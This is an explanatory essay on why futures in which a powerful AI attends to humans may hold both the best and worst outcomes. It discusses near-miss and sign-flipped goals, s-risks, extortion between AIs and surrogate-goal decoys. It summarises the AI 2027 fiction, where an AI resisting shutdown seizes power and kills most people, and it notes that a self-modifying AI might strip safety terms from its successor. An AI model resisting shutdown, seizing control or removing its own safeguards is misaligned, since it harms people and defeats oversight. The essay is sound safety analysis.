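# Why futures that attend to humans contain both the best and worst outcomes

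## The claim and the terms needed to state it

Research on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence often starts from a hypothetical system so capable that its goals, rather than any human decision, determine what happens to the Earth and much of the space around it. What happens to people then depends largely on whether those goals mention them. The standard example of a goal that doesn't is making as many paperclips as possible. A machine with that goal would use the atoms in human bodies without malice, because they could become paperclips and, according to a debate on the economics site Econlib (2016), leaving anyone alive would mean fewer paperclips.

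A machine with a goal about people, such as that they be happy, numerous, or obedient, can't treat them as raw material, because the goal fails without them. It has a reason to keep them, and also a reason to change them until they fit the goal. The result could be better than anything in history if the goal matches what people want for themselves, but if it doesn't, they may have to live with the mistake for as long as the machine runs. Some writers conclude that the best and worst futures are both ones in which a powerful AI attends to humans, with the paperclip future somewhere between them.

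That conclusion conflates several claims of very different strength. One is nearly a tautology, while another is a guess about which goals engineers are likely to produce, and informed people disagree about that guess.

### Terms and the zero point

A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the AI tries to make that number as high as it can. An *indifferent optimizer* is a powerful AI, such as the paperclip machine, whose goals give no weight, positive or negative, to what happens to people. A *goal that refers to people* is one whose fulfilment depends on the existence, number or condition of humans. Serving people and tormenting them are both goals of this kind.

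The *zero point* is a future with no people and no other minds that can feel. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, apply the same convention to single lives. They score a predominantly happy life at +1, a predominantly unhappy one at −1 and never existing at 0, so that a future falls below zero once the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones. To show that some lives do fall below the line, they cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illness, most of whom rated being bedridden or dependent on a feeding tube as worse than death. (These were judgements about conditions in prospect, as Sotala and Gloor concede, rather than reports from people living in them.)

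Zero is only a reference point for extinction, like the freezing point of water on the Celsius scale, chosen so that any outcome worse than extinction has a negative value. It doesn't imply that extinction is harmless. Someone who regards extinction as a catastrophe can express that as the distance between zero and the value of the good future that was lost.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses almost the same dividing line in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He calls an AI outcome a *hyperexistential risk* if it is worse than everyone dying quickly and the universe filling up with paperclips. Unlike the zero point, his baseline includes everyone's deaths. This difference is small on any scale that adds lives together, because eight billion is a tiny number compared with the populations of futures in which a single star might support 10^25 minds, an estimate that Sotala and Gloor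 cite.

An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on a scale that is large relative to all the suffering otherwise expected in the future. Sotala and Gloor instead compare it with all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. Such an outcome can still have a total above zero. Suppose a future has 10^20 people, of whom one in a thousand is miserable and the rest are happy. Counting +1 for each happy life and −1 for each miserable one, it scores 0.998 × 10^20, close to the maximum for its population. It also contains 10^17 miserable lives, roughly a million times the number of humans who have ever lived. So the future with the most suffering need not be the one with the lowest total.

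The remaining terms name ways things can go wrong. A *near miss* is an AI whose goals come close to human values but differ in a way that makes the outcome very bad. Safety engineers use the phrase differently, for an accident that almost happened and hurt nobody. In an example from an essay on Brian Tomasik's site Reducing Suffering, people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, but its notion of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it builds have depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. An extreme near miss is a *sign flip*, an error that makes an AI minimize what its builders meant it to maximize. *Distorted preservation* is a future in which an AI keeps people in existence in a condition they would reject. *Instrumental suffering* is suffering that an AI causes as a means to some other goal or as a by-product of pursuing it.

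### The dartboard

In an analogy from informal debate about AI safety, a dartboard hangs on a wall, and each point on the wall or board is a goal that an AI might end up with. The bullseye is what people want, and it scores very high. The rest of the board holds goals that resemble this but don't match it, and some of them score far below zero. The wall around the board holds goals that have nothing to do with people, such as making paperclips, and these score zero.

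The reasoning behind the scores is that suffering and happy minds are both very specific arrangements of matter, so a machine that optimizes something unrelated would almost never produce either by accident. (The machine's own mind, if it has feelings, would be an exception.) But goals close to human ones already include a concept of suffering, so a small error can make the AI produce suffering instead of avoiding it.

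The dartboard shows how good or bad each outcome would be, but not how likely a dart is to land there. One argument is that a dart will probably hit the board. Everybody who builds an AI wants it to do something they want, and fairly obvious techniques might be enough to give it a goal with some odd, loose relation to that, even if nobody knows how to get an exact match. If so, the dart was never realistically going to miss the board, and better aim mostly brings it closer to the bullseye. The reply is that the board has no sharp edge, because resemblance to human goals comes in degrees. If better aim raises the danger near the rim, anyone who thinks it lowers the danger further in has to explain why. An AI with more interest in minds might also create a great many more of them, for better or worse.

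Another version of the picture is a landscape. A flat plain represents the AIs that kill everyone, and a tall, thin peak represents the one that gets things right. A pit surrounds the peak and is astronomically deeper than the peak is high. The pit's depth is an extra assumption that the dartboard version doesn't require.

### Four claims in one

The claim about the best and worst futures comes apart into four.

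1. Exclusion: an indifferent optimizer removes people.
2. Containment: the extremes of human welfare therefore lie in futures where people remain.
3. Leverage: an AI whose goal refers to people pushes their condition far from neutral.
4. Concentration: most of the probability, or most of the expected value, of both extremes lies in futures where the AI's goal refers to people.

Containment nearly follows from exclusion if only human welfare counts. Let W be the total welfare of everyone in a future, with happy lives adding to W and miserable ones subtracting from it. If exclusion holds, every future that an indifferent optimizer controls has no people, so W = 0. If at least one possible future has W > 0 and at least one has W < 0, then neither the highest nor the lowest value of W can occur under an indifferent optimizer. So if some powerful AI is in control, both extremes must occur under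 AIs whose goals refer to people.

The proof is valid but easy, mostly because it counts only a kind of welfare that can't exist without people. It also has two weak points.

Exclusion may be false. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, an essay from May 2012 or earlier ("FAI" means friendly AI), disputes that an AI built without regard for people would almost certainly consume them, because it might have modest goals or prefer not to destroy complicated things that it could never restore. The essay's one example is evolution, a blind optimizing process that nevertheless produced a species that signs treaties to protect whales. One example is weak evidence, and humans eat many other animals. Still, if an indifferent AI did leave people alone, their descendants could reach a very good or very bad condition without its help.

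The welfare of beings other than humans may also count. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that builds worker programs able to feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to steer them. A future full of such workers could have a value far below zero even if it contained no humans.

Leverage does not follow from containment. An AI might have the goal of making paperclips while never letting the human population fall below ten thousand. This goal refers to people, since it fails if they die out. But once ten thousand of them have a valley and enough food, the AI has no further reason to make their lives better or worse. They might do tolerably well or rather badly. The extremes of human welfare would still lie among AIs whose goals refer to people, as containment requires, but this AI would be nowhere near those extremes. Leverage needs the further premise that the goal rewards the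 AI for increasing something in people's condition without limit.

Concentration needs a further premise about how often each kind of goal occurs. Yudkowsky, for example, holds that the worst outcomes require an AI that specifically wants, or at least identifies, the states that people value least, which is close to containment for the bottom of the scale. He does not infer that such outcomes are likely, because he thinks most simple utility functions lead to a universe in which everyone is merely dead, and far fewer lead to a hyperexistential catastrophe. He still worries about one because it would be so bad that even a very small probability of it is worth working to avoid. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* likewise treats the worst s-risks as much less likely than human extinction.

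Tomasik, who wrote the fullest account of near misses, is not sure of concentration either. In the Reducing Suffering essay, he says it is not obvious that near-miss AIs carry more total risk of suffering than paperclip machines or fully aligned AIs do. For instance, the AI with the faulty idea of happiness might share enough human values to rule out the worst agonies. He grants that something like a sign flip could be bad enough to make near misses the greater risk even at a low probability, but says he does not know enough to hold a firm opinion.

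### Containing the worst outcome without being worse

An example with made-up numbers shows how far containment is from a verdict. Let every future under an indifferent optimizer score 0. Let an AI whose goal refers to people produce a score of −1,000 in one case out of a hundred and +20 in the other ninety-nine. The worst outcome by a long way belongs to the AI that refers to people. Yet the average for that AI is

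(99 × 20 − 1 × 1,000) / 100 = +9.8,

which beats the indifferent optimizer's 0.

Modest changes to the numbers can reverse the ranking. If the bad case scores −2,000 instead, the average drops to −0.2. If it stays at −1,000 but has a 2% chance of happening, the average is −0.4. In every version, a small share of the probability accounts for all of the expected harm, so the statement of concentration has to distinguish "most of the probability" from "most of the expected value". Two people can agree that the worst future needs an AI that attends to people, yet one may still want AIs to attend to people while the other prefers the paperclips. They differ on how bad the worst future would be and how likely it is, which containment does not specify.

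### Referring to people, caring about them, and caring in the way they would want

The phrase "cares about humans" covers at least three different properties of a goal, which causes much of the imprecision in discussions of this subject.

An AI can refer to people without valuing their welfare. Examples are the AI that keeps ten thousand people in a valley, one that maximizes the number of living humans, and one that maximizes the number of times a human presses an approval button. Exclusion, if true, shows only that an AI must refer to people for them to survive. It gives no reason to expect that an AI that keeps people alive also values their welfare.

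An AI can also care about people's welfare and act on that concern in ways they would hate. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* gives several examples. One AI loves mankind and concludes, through reasoning too long for anyone to check, that the kind thing is to kill everyone, as one would put down an ailing pet. It does this with a virus that makes people intensely happy until they die. Another cuts people's brains in two because the hemispheres have slightly different desires and it wants to satisfy both. A third wireheads everyone (stimulates their brains directly to give them pleasure) because it has concluded, perhaps correctly according to the essay, that this is what they want.

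The euthanasia case is awkward for the usual statement of the claim, because a goal that refers to people, and even favours them, produces a world without people. After a short, blissful interval, the future reaches the same zero point as it would under the paperclip machine. Wireheading raises a different difficulty. If people would reject it, it is a clear case of distorted preservation, but its score still depends on what welfare is. A wireheaded future may be among the best if welfare is pleasure, but it might be very bad if welfare is living a life one would choose.

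That leaves the AI that cares about people in the way they would want, which is the bullseye. Such an AI could still follow either what people want now or what they would want on reflection, and it could differ in whose wants and suffering it takes into account. *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, a paper from July 2026, warns that aligning powerful AI with present values could lock in society's moral failings. Center on Long-Term Risk's guide goes further, saying that aligning AI with human intent seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks.

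### Where the idea came from

The idea was in circulation by May 2012, when *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* argued that nearly friendly AIs can be more dangerous than AIs whose builders made no attempt at friendliness. In October 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit working on AI alignment, treated it as an open question. In the transcript of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he asks how "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" are distributed around friendly ones and how much extra effort it would take to get past them. He expected to learn the answer by trying to build such systems rather than through philosophical reasoning.

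In 2014 David Althaus wrote an explanation of near misses, which Tomasik's essay links to. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016), from the Foundational Research Institute, put near misses in their own category, between controlled AI that goes bad and uncontrolled AI. Sotala and Gloor, at the same institute, published a journal article on the wider subject in 2017 and noted that earlier work had mostly treated extinction by an indifferent AI as the worst case. Yudkowsky last edited his page in December 2017. Tomasik's essay is undated, but it refers to internet comments from 2017 and 2018, so it dates from 2018 or later. The essay adds that the risk from near misses is about zero if nobody does any alignment research, zero again if the research succeeds perfectly, and highest somewhere in between.

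*The case against AI alignment* is a December 2022 post listed at *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*. On the dartboard, the conclusion in its title would require the bad regions to outweigh the bullseye after each region's score is multiplied by the chance of hitting that region.

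## The case that an AI must keep people in its plans to produce either extreme

Keeping a person alive and content takes food, space, energy and effort, so it is seldom the most efficient way for a machine that can rearrange matter as it likes to achieve its goals. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), applies this reasoning to nearly every problem an AI might try to solve, and concludes that flourishing people will exist only if the AIs in charge care about exactly that.

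Horses are a small-scale precedent. Their numbers fell dramatically once cars could do their work, and many of those that remain are kept because people enjoy having them. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) makes the general claim that good things happen because some goal system values them and works to bring them about, so a wonderful future is no more likely to appear by itself than a universe of paperclips.

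The same reasoning covers people whom somebody keeps in a bad condition on purpose. For much of history the powerful had an economic reason to hold others in servitude, since they wanted the labour. Machines that do every job better take that reason away. Anyone still in servitude after that is there because whoever is in charge wants servants, perhaps for the pleasure of dominating them, and that wish refers to people as much as a wish for their happiness does. A jailer also has to feed the prisoners and stop them from dying, which an indifferent optimizer has no reason to do. (The argument doesn't reach instrumental suffering, which need not involve humans.)

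All of this depends on exclusion, the claim that an indifferent optimizer removes people. Its defenders give reasons beyond the usefulness of the atoms in human bodies. An AI that encloses the Sun to collect its energy freezes the Earth, whether or not it has any use for what lives there. It can also harvest the biosphere, as long as that yields more energy than it takes. And people who have just built one superintelligence might build a second that rivals the first.

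*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, lists fourteen chains from twelve speakers that end with a misaligned superintelligence eliminating humanity. One step in the pattern is that most possible goal structures have no place for humans. How common such goals are among all possible goals is weak evidence of which ones engineers will produce, but this section is only about where the extremes lie.

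Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) has a blunter version: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He was explaining that he was asking only for a decent chance that somebody lives. Taken literally, the sentence would rule out an AI that keeps people alive and treats them badly, but the website of the 2025 book describes several such AIs.

### A toy model

Suppose a future contains N people who all have the same quality of life, q. This runs from −1, the worst life possible, through 0, which is no better or worse than never existing, up to 1. The value of the future is

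V = N × q.

An indifferent optimizer sets N to 0, so V is 0 and q drops out.

An AI whose goal is for people's lives to go well might keep 10 billion people at q = 1, for a value of +10 billion. To reach that value, its goal has to include the number of people as well as their quality of life. If the goal were only a high average, the AI could keep a single blissful person and achieve a perfect average with V = 1.

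Now suppose an AI's goal is to get 10 billion people to signal their approval. The goal doesn't include q, so q depends on which method of getting approval uses the least energy. Say it takes three units of energy a day to keep a person contented and sincerely approving, two to keep a person terrified, because of the guards and the injuries, and one to keep a person sedated and pressing the button out of habit. The AI sedates everybody. If a sedated life has q = −0.3, the value of the future is −3 billion.

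If contented people instead took the fewest resources to keep, perhaps because they need so little supervision, q might be 0.5 and V would be +5 billion. The difference between the two futures is enormous for the people in them. The AI's goal affects how those people live but isn't about how well their lives go, so the AI has no preference between the futures and gets its 10 billion signals either way.

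A goal of leaving people alone refers to people, because the AI fails if it meddles with them, but it doesn't push q up or down or fix N. Suppose 8 billion people have an average q of 0.2 on the day the AI takes control, so that V is 1.6 billion. A century later V could be much higher or below zero, but people will have caused the change themselves. Like the goal of keeping ten thousand people alive in a valley, this goal is an exception to leverage, the claim that goals referring to people push people's condition far from neutral.

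The exception, leaving people alone, has some problems. The AI has to decide what counts as meddling, and if people start work on a second superintelligence, it must either stop them or let them replace it. Leaving people alone may also limit how good the future can get. People confined to one planet can't become very numerous, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that ruining all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if the humans in the remainder were happy. But these are objections to leaving people alone as a policy, and they don't show that leverage holds as a general rule.

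### When one value is missing

Reaching q = 1 is harder than the model suggests, because a good life seems to need many things at once. *Value is Fragile* imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. The mind works out the single best experience and replays it forever, everywhere it can reach.

*Value is Fragile* argues that most possible optimizers would not share human boredom. They would explore for as long as it was useful, since an agent that gets stuck repeating itself never discovers anything better, and then exploit the best thing they had found. Somebody who chose restaurants purely to maximize the quality of dinner would do the same, trying a fair number, settling on the best, and eating there every night. Wanting a change even after finding the best place is a peculiarity that evolution gave to humans.

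The essay has two further cases. In one, a mind values the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so it goes around feeling that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. In the other, a mind values everything people do except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but there is nobody there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible.)

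These futures don't all get the same score. A universe of discoveries with nobody to feel anything scores exactly zero, the same as the paperclips, even though the machine that made it shared nearly every human value. The endlessly repeated best moment is hard to score for the same reason as wireheading. Its q might be close to 1 if welfare is pleasure, but close to 0 if a good life needs variety or real achievements. Yudkowsky takes the second view and calls such futures "dull" and "null", which are far from hellish. He adds that losing a single value doesn't always ruin everything, but that there is more than one value whose loss would. The missing-value cases are therefore evidence that few possible futures are near the top of the scale, but they provide very little evidence about the bottom.

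These scenarios are also poor forecasts, according to their own proponents. The book's website repeats the story of the world without novelty but calls it implausible, because engineers who could make a superintelligence care about everything good except novelty could almost surely also stop it from acting before they had finished.

The story also assumes that somebody loads human values into the machine one at a time and forgets one. An AI could in principle have a single goal that refers to humanity and to whatever people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser, so nobody would need a complete list of values. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this would be easier than settling all of moral philosophy in advance. They still think it is out of reach for AIs that engineers grow by training instead of designing part by part, and they expect plenty of trouble with how the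 AI interprets "humanity" and "trying to do".

### When a concept is wrong

Tomasik's near miss, in which an AI has a slightly wrong notion of a happy mind, is an example of that kind of trouble. In his essay on Reducing Suffering, he calls the scenario MisconfiguredMinds and stresses that the suffering in it is incidental. The AI is not trying to hurt anyone, so the density of suffering should be vastly lower than in a world designed for torment. In the toy model, q would be below zero, possibly only slightly. The damage comes from a large N, because the AI was told to make as many happy creatures as possible.

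The instruction to fill space with happy creatures is therefore at least as dangerous as the error. Tomasik points out that negative utilitarians, who want to reduce suffering and put no weight on creating happiness, would never give an AI that instruction, so a machine with their values would avoid this particular disaster.

Extending an AI's concern beyond humans could make a bad outcome worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate roughly 28 cows with the resources needed to simulate one person. If a cow's welfare matters a tenth as much as a human's, those cows would have 2.8 humans' worth of experience, so if the experience is bad, there would be 2.8 times as much of it. Tomasik calls the neuron comparison a crude calculation for illustration. Still, the direction of the effect seems right, because an AI whose goal covers more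 kinds of mind has more freedom to pick the kind that takes the fewest resources to produce in bulk.

Many mistakes about happiness would do no such harm. An AI whose idea of a happy mind was just a smiling face could meet its target with dolls, and V would be 0. V falls below zero only if the AI's concept of happiness is accurate enough that it builds things that feel, but wrong enough that they suffer. Tomasik suggests that many near-miss AIs might make the harmless sort of error, misunderstanding sentience and so creating far less of it than an AI that shared human values would.

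Human charity has already produced a case like this. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free. The practice began with the spontaneous release of animals that were about to die, but it has become a business. Buddhist organizations have ordered birds in bulk from retailers, while hunters waited near the release site to catch them again. The buyers care about the birds, but their idea of rescue leaves out how the birds became captive. Hunters trap birds for this purpose only because people care about them. Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals still prevents more suffering overall than it creates, but he worries that the same might not be true of a machine with far more power.

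### When other preferences edit the people

An AI could have a complete and correctly understood wish to preserve people and still do something terrible with them because it also wants other things.

This matters for a common hope about AIs that are mostly indifferent to people. Modern systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which the idea of free people getting what they want turns up fairly often. Perhaps an AI will pick that up as one preference among billions and devote a billionth of the universe to it, which would still be a great many stars. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs will collect preferences this way, which looks to them like a human quirk rooted in peer pressure and tribal life. (If an AI did absorb whatever its training text mentioned, with no bias towards things people speak of fondly, they think it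 would care about Hell about as much as Heaven.) But they grant the premise to see where it leads.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an analogy to human conservationists. Given unlimited power over nature, most people who want to preserve it would not keep it exactly as it is. They would get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children, and they would at least want an anaesthetic for hosts that insect larvae eat alive. They sincerely want to preserve nature, but they also dislike pain, so the result would be a compromise between the two. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would want to change them too, and they doubt that the results would be pretty.

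Some made-up weights show why a small budget doesn't solve this. Suppose an AI gives weight 1 to people living as they choose, weight 5 to people being predictable, and a weight of billions to matters unrelated to people. The first two preferences are about the same people, so wherever freedom and predictability conflict, predictability outweighs freedom five to one. A larger share of the universe would only mean more people edited in the same way. The hope that a small share would be set aside for people to use as they wish depends on no other preference being about what people should be like. That is a strange assumption to make about preferences learned from human writing, since so much of that writing is about what people should be like.

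The editing argument doesn't establish whether the edits would make people better or worse off. Removing parasites is good for the animals that have them, and an AI that happened to dislike human pain might edit people in ways that raised q. The argument supports distorted preservation, in which people live in a condition they would reject, but it doesn't establish whether such a life is worse than no life at all.

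### Seven ways to care a little

Even if no other preference interferes, the phrase "free people getting what they want" can be interpreted in many ways. The website lists seven things an AI might do in its name. The scores in the last column are rough guesses at the sign of V for humans and are not part of the original list.

| What the AI does | What happens to people | V |
|---|---|---|
| Grants any wish, within a small budget of energy and matter and with no safeguards | Somebody soon wishes for humanity's destruction | 0 |
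| Separates people so that they can't kill one another, then grants each of them limited wishes | All but the most careful ruin their minds or their lives | Probably negative |
| Builds a small world and satisfies every apparent preference, including spite and vengeance | Pain and cruelty fill the world | Negative |
| Governs for ever by the values of the 2020s | People grow wiser over tens of thousands of years, and the rules chafe more and more | Perhaps positive, well short of the best |
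| Lets people change, but steers the change towards its own odd tastes | They become something they would not have wanted to be | Unclear |
| Counts nearly all living things equally as "people" | Nematodes, the most numerous animals, get a paradise | Near 0 |
| Digitizes everyone's brain, puts the copies in a simulation and leaves them be | The first to master the simulation rule it as dictators until the stars die out | Probably negative |

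Yudkowsky and Soares say outright that these are examples, not predictions. They expect that events will never start down this path, and that if events did, they would take a much weirder route. The list is meant to show how many kinds of slight concern exist and how few of them lead anywhere wonderful, and it does so well. It can't show what share of all possible kinds turn out badly, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose the examples to make a point.

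In four of the seven cases (the two wish-granting AIs, the one that indulges spite, and the one with the simulation), people do most of the damage themselves, and the AI provides the means or the setting. The AI with the simulation has the goal of leaving people alone but carries it out carelessly. It puts no pressure on q, yet q may still end up very low because the setting it chose lets one person gain total power over the rest. So leaving people alone is an exception to leverage, but it does not guarantee a mild outcome.

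### The creatures in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a well-known fictional scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, has an approval-seeking AI of roughly this type. In it, an imaginary company's AI, Agent-4, learns in training to succeed at difficult tasks. Agent-4 wants, roughly, to keep doing AI research, keep gaining knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It has almost no concern for what humans prefer. In the "race" ending, a successor that carries on its aims takes over the world.

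In mid-2030 that successor kills most people within hours, using biological weapons it has already spread through the population, and sends drones after the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for later study or revival. Datacenters and laboratories then cover the Earth. Bioengineered creatures, which are to humans what corgis are to wolves, live among them. They sit in office-like rooms all day, looking at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

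The ending exposes a weak point in the toy model, which assumed that an AI seeking human approval would keep actual humans to provide it. Agent-4's drives require only someone who looks at the work and is pleased with it, and a purpose-built creature fits that description better than the existing people do. A goal can therefore come close to referring to people without protecting any of them.

If the creatures don't count as people, human welfare in this future is zero, as it would be with paperclips. If they do count, q may well be above zero, since they seem to enjoy themselves. The result is grotesque either way, but it isn't near the bottom of the scale. The stored brains are more worrying, or more hopeful, because an AI could later revive them and treat them in any way at all. The scenario is presented as one of many possible futures, so it illustrates what an AI's goal might lead to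 and isn't evidence that events will go this way.

### Shaped by the AI, but how extreme?

Most of these cases end badly, or at least in a stunted outcome, but hardly any look like the worst thing that could happen to people. An optimizer takes the quantity in its goal to an extreme, and welfare follows only if the two are tightly linked. For most goals that refer to people, they aren't. For example, the AI whose goal is approval gets as much approval as it can, at whatever q takes the fewest resources.

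The resource argument for why an indifferent optimizer would avoid both extremes also applies to most AIs whose goals refer to people. Perfect lives are an inefficient way to get approval signals or head counts. Lives of unrelieved agony are probably inefficient too, since people in agony behave erratically and die early. Defenders of the claim don't usually extend the argument to these AIs.

They can reply that V depends on N as well as q. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that 10^25 minds could exist around a single star. If an AI creates that many and gets them very slightly wrong, at q = −0.01, the total is −10^23, which is ten trillion times worse than 10 billion people living the worst lives possible. A goal that rewards the AI for creating more minds can therefore turn a small error in quality into an enormous loss, and an AI that stays in control until the stars burn out has time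 to add many more lives.

This reply works only if "extreme" means very far from zero, rather than the best or worst future possible, because the same 10^25 minds at q = −1 would be a hundred times worse. It also applies only to goals with no upper limit on numbers. Numbers would not multiply in this way under an AI that governs forever by the values of the 2020s, or one that wants exactly 10 billion approvals.

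According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI will produce the best possible outcome only if flourishing people are part of what it most prefers among the outcomes it can reach. Likewise, it will produce the worst only if wretched people are. An AI that deliberately minimized human values, the case that most worries Yudkowsky in his writing on hyperexistential risk, would meet this second condition, but an AI that wanted 10 billion people to press a button would not.

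## The case that a goal describing human values also describes their opposite

Hardly anybody would deliberately build an AI that minimizes human values, but Yudkowsky worries that people could do so by accident while trying to build one that serves them. An AI that serves human values needs some way to tell better outcomes from worse ones, and a complete ranking of outcomes includes the worst. If an AI holds an explicit copy of a utility function V that captures everything people care about, it has all the information it needs to find the outcome with the lowest V. It avoids that outcome only because it is instructed to maximize V.

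### One minus sign

In the toy model, V is the number of people multiplied by their quality of life, q. With room for 10^25 people, an AI that maximizes V creates them all at q = 1, and one that maximizes −V creates the same number at q = −1. Both need the same knowledge of minds and the same ability to keep people alive for a very long time.

Most goals are harmless when their sign is flipped, or at least no worse than extinction. The outcomes below are guesses at the easiest way to satisfy each flipped goal.

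| Original goal | What the AI does after a sign flip | V |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | Destroys paperclips and anyone who might make more | 0 |
| Collect signals of human approval | Makes sure that nobody is left to approve | 0 |
| Create happiness, with suffering counting for nothing | Makes sure that nobody is happy, most easily by emptying the universe | 0 |
| Maximize V | Creates as many people as possible and makes them as miserable as possible | −10^25 |

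Only the last goal distinguishes between outcomes below zero. The happiness goal comes from Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering, where he jokes that safety under a flipped sign may be the only good argument for valuing happiness and ignoring suffering. (An empty universe and a miserable one would tie at the bottom of that goal, so a flipped AI would have no preference between them.)

In Tomasik's SignFlip thought experiment, an AI has a perfect representation of humanity's utility function until a cosmic ray, a particle from space that can change a bit of computer memory, reverses the function's sign. He presents it as a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. In this scenario, the more accurately people specify their values, the worse the result. For example, if someone had persuaded the rest of humanity that insects matter, the AI would torment ants and cockroaches too.

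He also gives an example from Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether a security warning sent to its chairman, John Podesta, was genuine. The man who replied says he meant to type "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. Gibberish would have done no harm, but this reply was dangerous because everything else in it made sense.

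Yudkowsky responds that an AI's design should be far from any design that would produce a fate worse than death, a principle called separation from hyperexistential risk. Distance here means roughly how much has to go wrong, and in how specific a way, before one design behaves like the other.

Engineers don't usually require a design to be far from designs that would fail badly. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close in design to one that gets −34, and people just try to prevent the error. Yudkowsky thinks that is plausibly the best anyone can do about extinction too, because an AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if somebody removed its internal limits. Fates worse than death are a much narrower class of outcomes, so he thinks designers can keep an AI's design far from any that would cause them.

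### Threats

An AI that cares about people can also help bring about their worst outcome, even if its goals contain no error. Suppose a second AI wants only paperclips. It gains nothing directly from hurting people, but if the first AI would hand over resources to prevent that harm, the ability to hurt people becomes valuable to the second AI.

Say that a successful threat would bring the paperclip AI 100 units of material, while carrying out the threat after a refusal would cost it 10. If the first AI gives in 30% of the time, making the threat is worth

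0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 = +23

units on average. If the first AI didn't care about people, it would never give in, the threat would be worth −10, and the paperclip AI wouldn't bother. (Once the victim has refused, going through with the threat is a pure cost, so the calculation assumes that the paperclip AI has bound itself in advance to do so. Otherwise nobody would believe it.)

Yudkowsky points out that the most effective threat against an AI that maximizes V is to minimize V. The threat need not be that extreme. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Tobias Baumann considers an AI that infers what people want, and expects threats against it to involve whatever violates those preferences most effectively, such as killing people.

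This affects containment, the claim that the best and worst outcomes occur under AIs whose goals refer to people. The proof of that claim assumed a single AI in control. Here an indifferent optimizer does the harm, and its victim is an AI that cares about people. The worst outcome still depends on someone caring about people, but that can be someone other than the AI that causes it. Humans could also fill this role, since those with anything left to surrender would give it up to protect one another.

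### A decoy

An apparently easy fix for both problems is to give the AI something else to avoid. Yudkowsky considers adding a term W to the utility function,

U = V + W,

so that some harmless event counts as the worst thing that could possibly happen. His example is a sheet of paper bearing one particular long number, which a standard formula computes from a nonsense word. A working AI avoids printing the number, which takes no effort. An AI with a flipped sign fills the universe with these sheets, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Someone who wants to extort the AI threatens to print them.

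For this to work, W has to get worse with every sheet. Suppose that spending all available resources on torment would bring V down to −100, while spending them all on paper would bring W down to −200. A flipped AI that puts a share f of its resources into paper and the rest into torment gets

U = −100(1 − f) − 200f = −100 − 100f,

which is lowest when f = 1 and everything goes into paper. If W were a one-off penalty of 200 for the first sheet, the flipped AI would print one sheet and spend the rest of its resources on torment. Baumann gives similar advice about threats. If the decoy is all-or-nothing, a threatener who wants to raise the stakes may add the original goal to the threat, whereas a decoy without an upper limit lets the threatener raise the stakes by promising more of it.

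According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed such decoys in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann named them *surrogate goals* the next year, and Yudkowsky arrived at a similar idea independently. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's firm unless Bob leaves the market. If Bob's AI agent minds the rival burning $100 as much as it minds the advertisements, the rival can threaten to burn the money instead. The agent may still give in, so Bob is no better protected against losing the market. But if it refuses and the rival carries out that threat, Bob isn't harmed.

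The rival has to believe that the agent really minds, and that is hard to achieve. Baumann's example of a decoy is a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. He explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) that people judge what an agent values largely from what it does. An agent that does nothing to prevent platinum spheres doesn't seem to care about them, but spending resources on preventing them is wasteful. AIs whose goals others could inspect directly would avoid this problem.

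The decoy can also fail because of other people's goals. Suppose Alice's relatives want her to live and each of them has a different decoy. Threatening Alice's decoy would pressure only Alice, but threatening her life would pressure the whole family, so a threatener who wants the family's money may prefer to threaten her life.

Oesterheld and colleagues gave language-model agents a decoy in 101 invented scenarios. Extra training, or a procedure that translated decoy threats into ordinary ones, worked much better than a prompt explaining the idea at getting the agents to treat decoy threats like real ones. In preliminary trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones until the researchers told them not to.

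### Why the AI might remove the decoy

Yudkowsky thinks the simple decoy fails in an AI that can rewrite itself or design its successor. Such an AI judges a proposed change by its current utility function. It counts the sheets of paper as the worst possible event, so it has a strong reason to work out what could lead to them. The only reason anyone would print that number is that the AI's utility function singles it out, so the obvious way to prevent the papers is to leave W out of the successor. U is therefore not *reflectively consistent*, because an agent that had U would choose to replace it.

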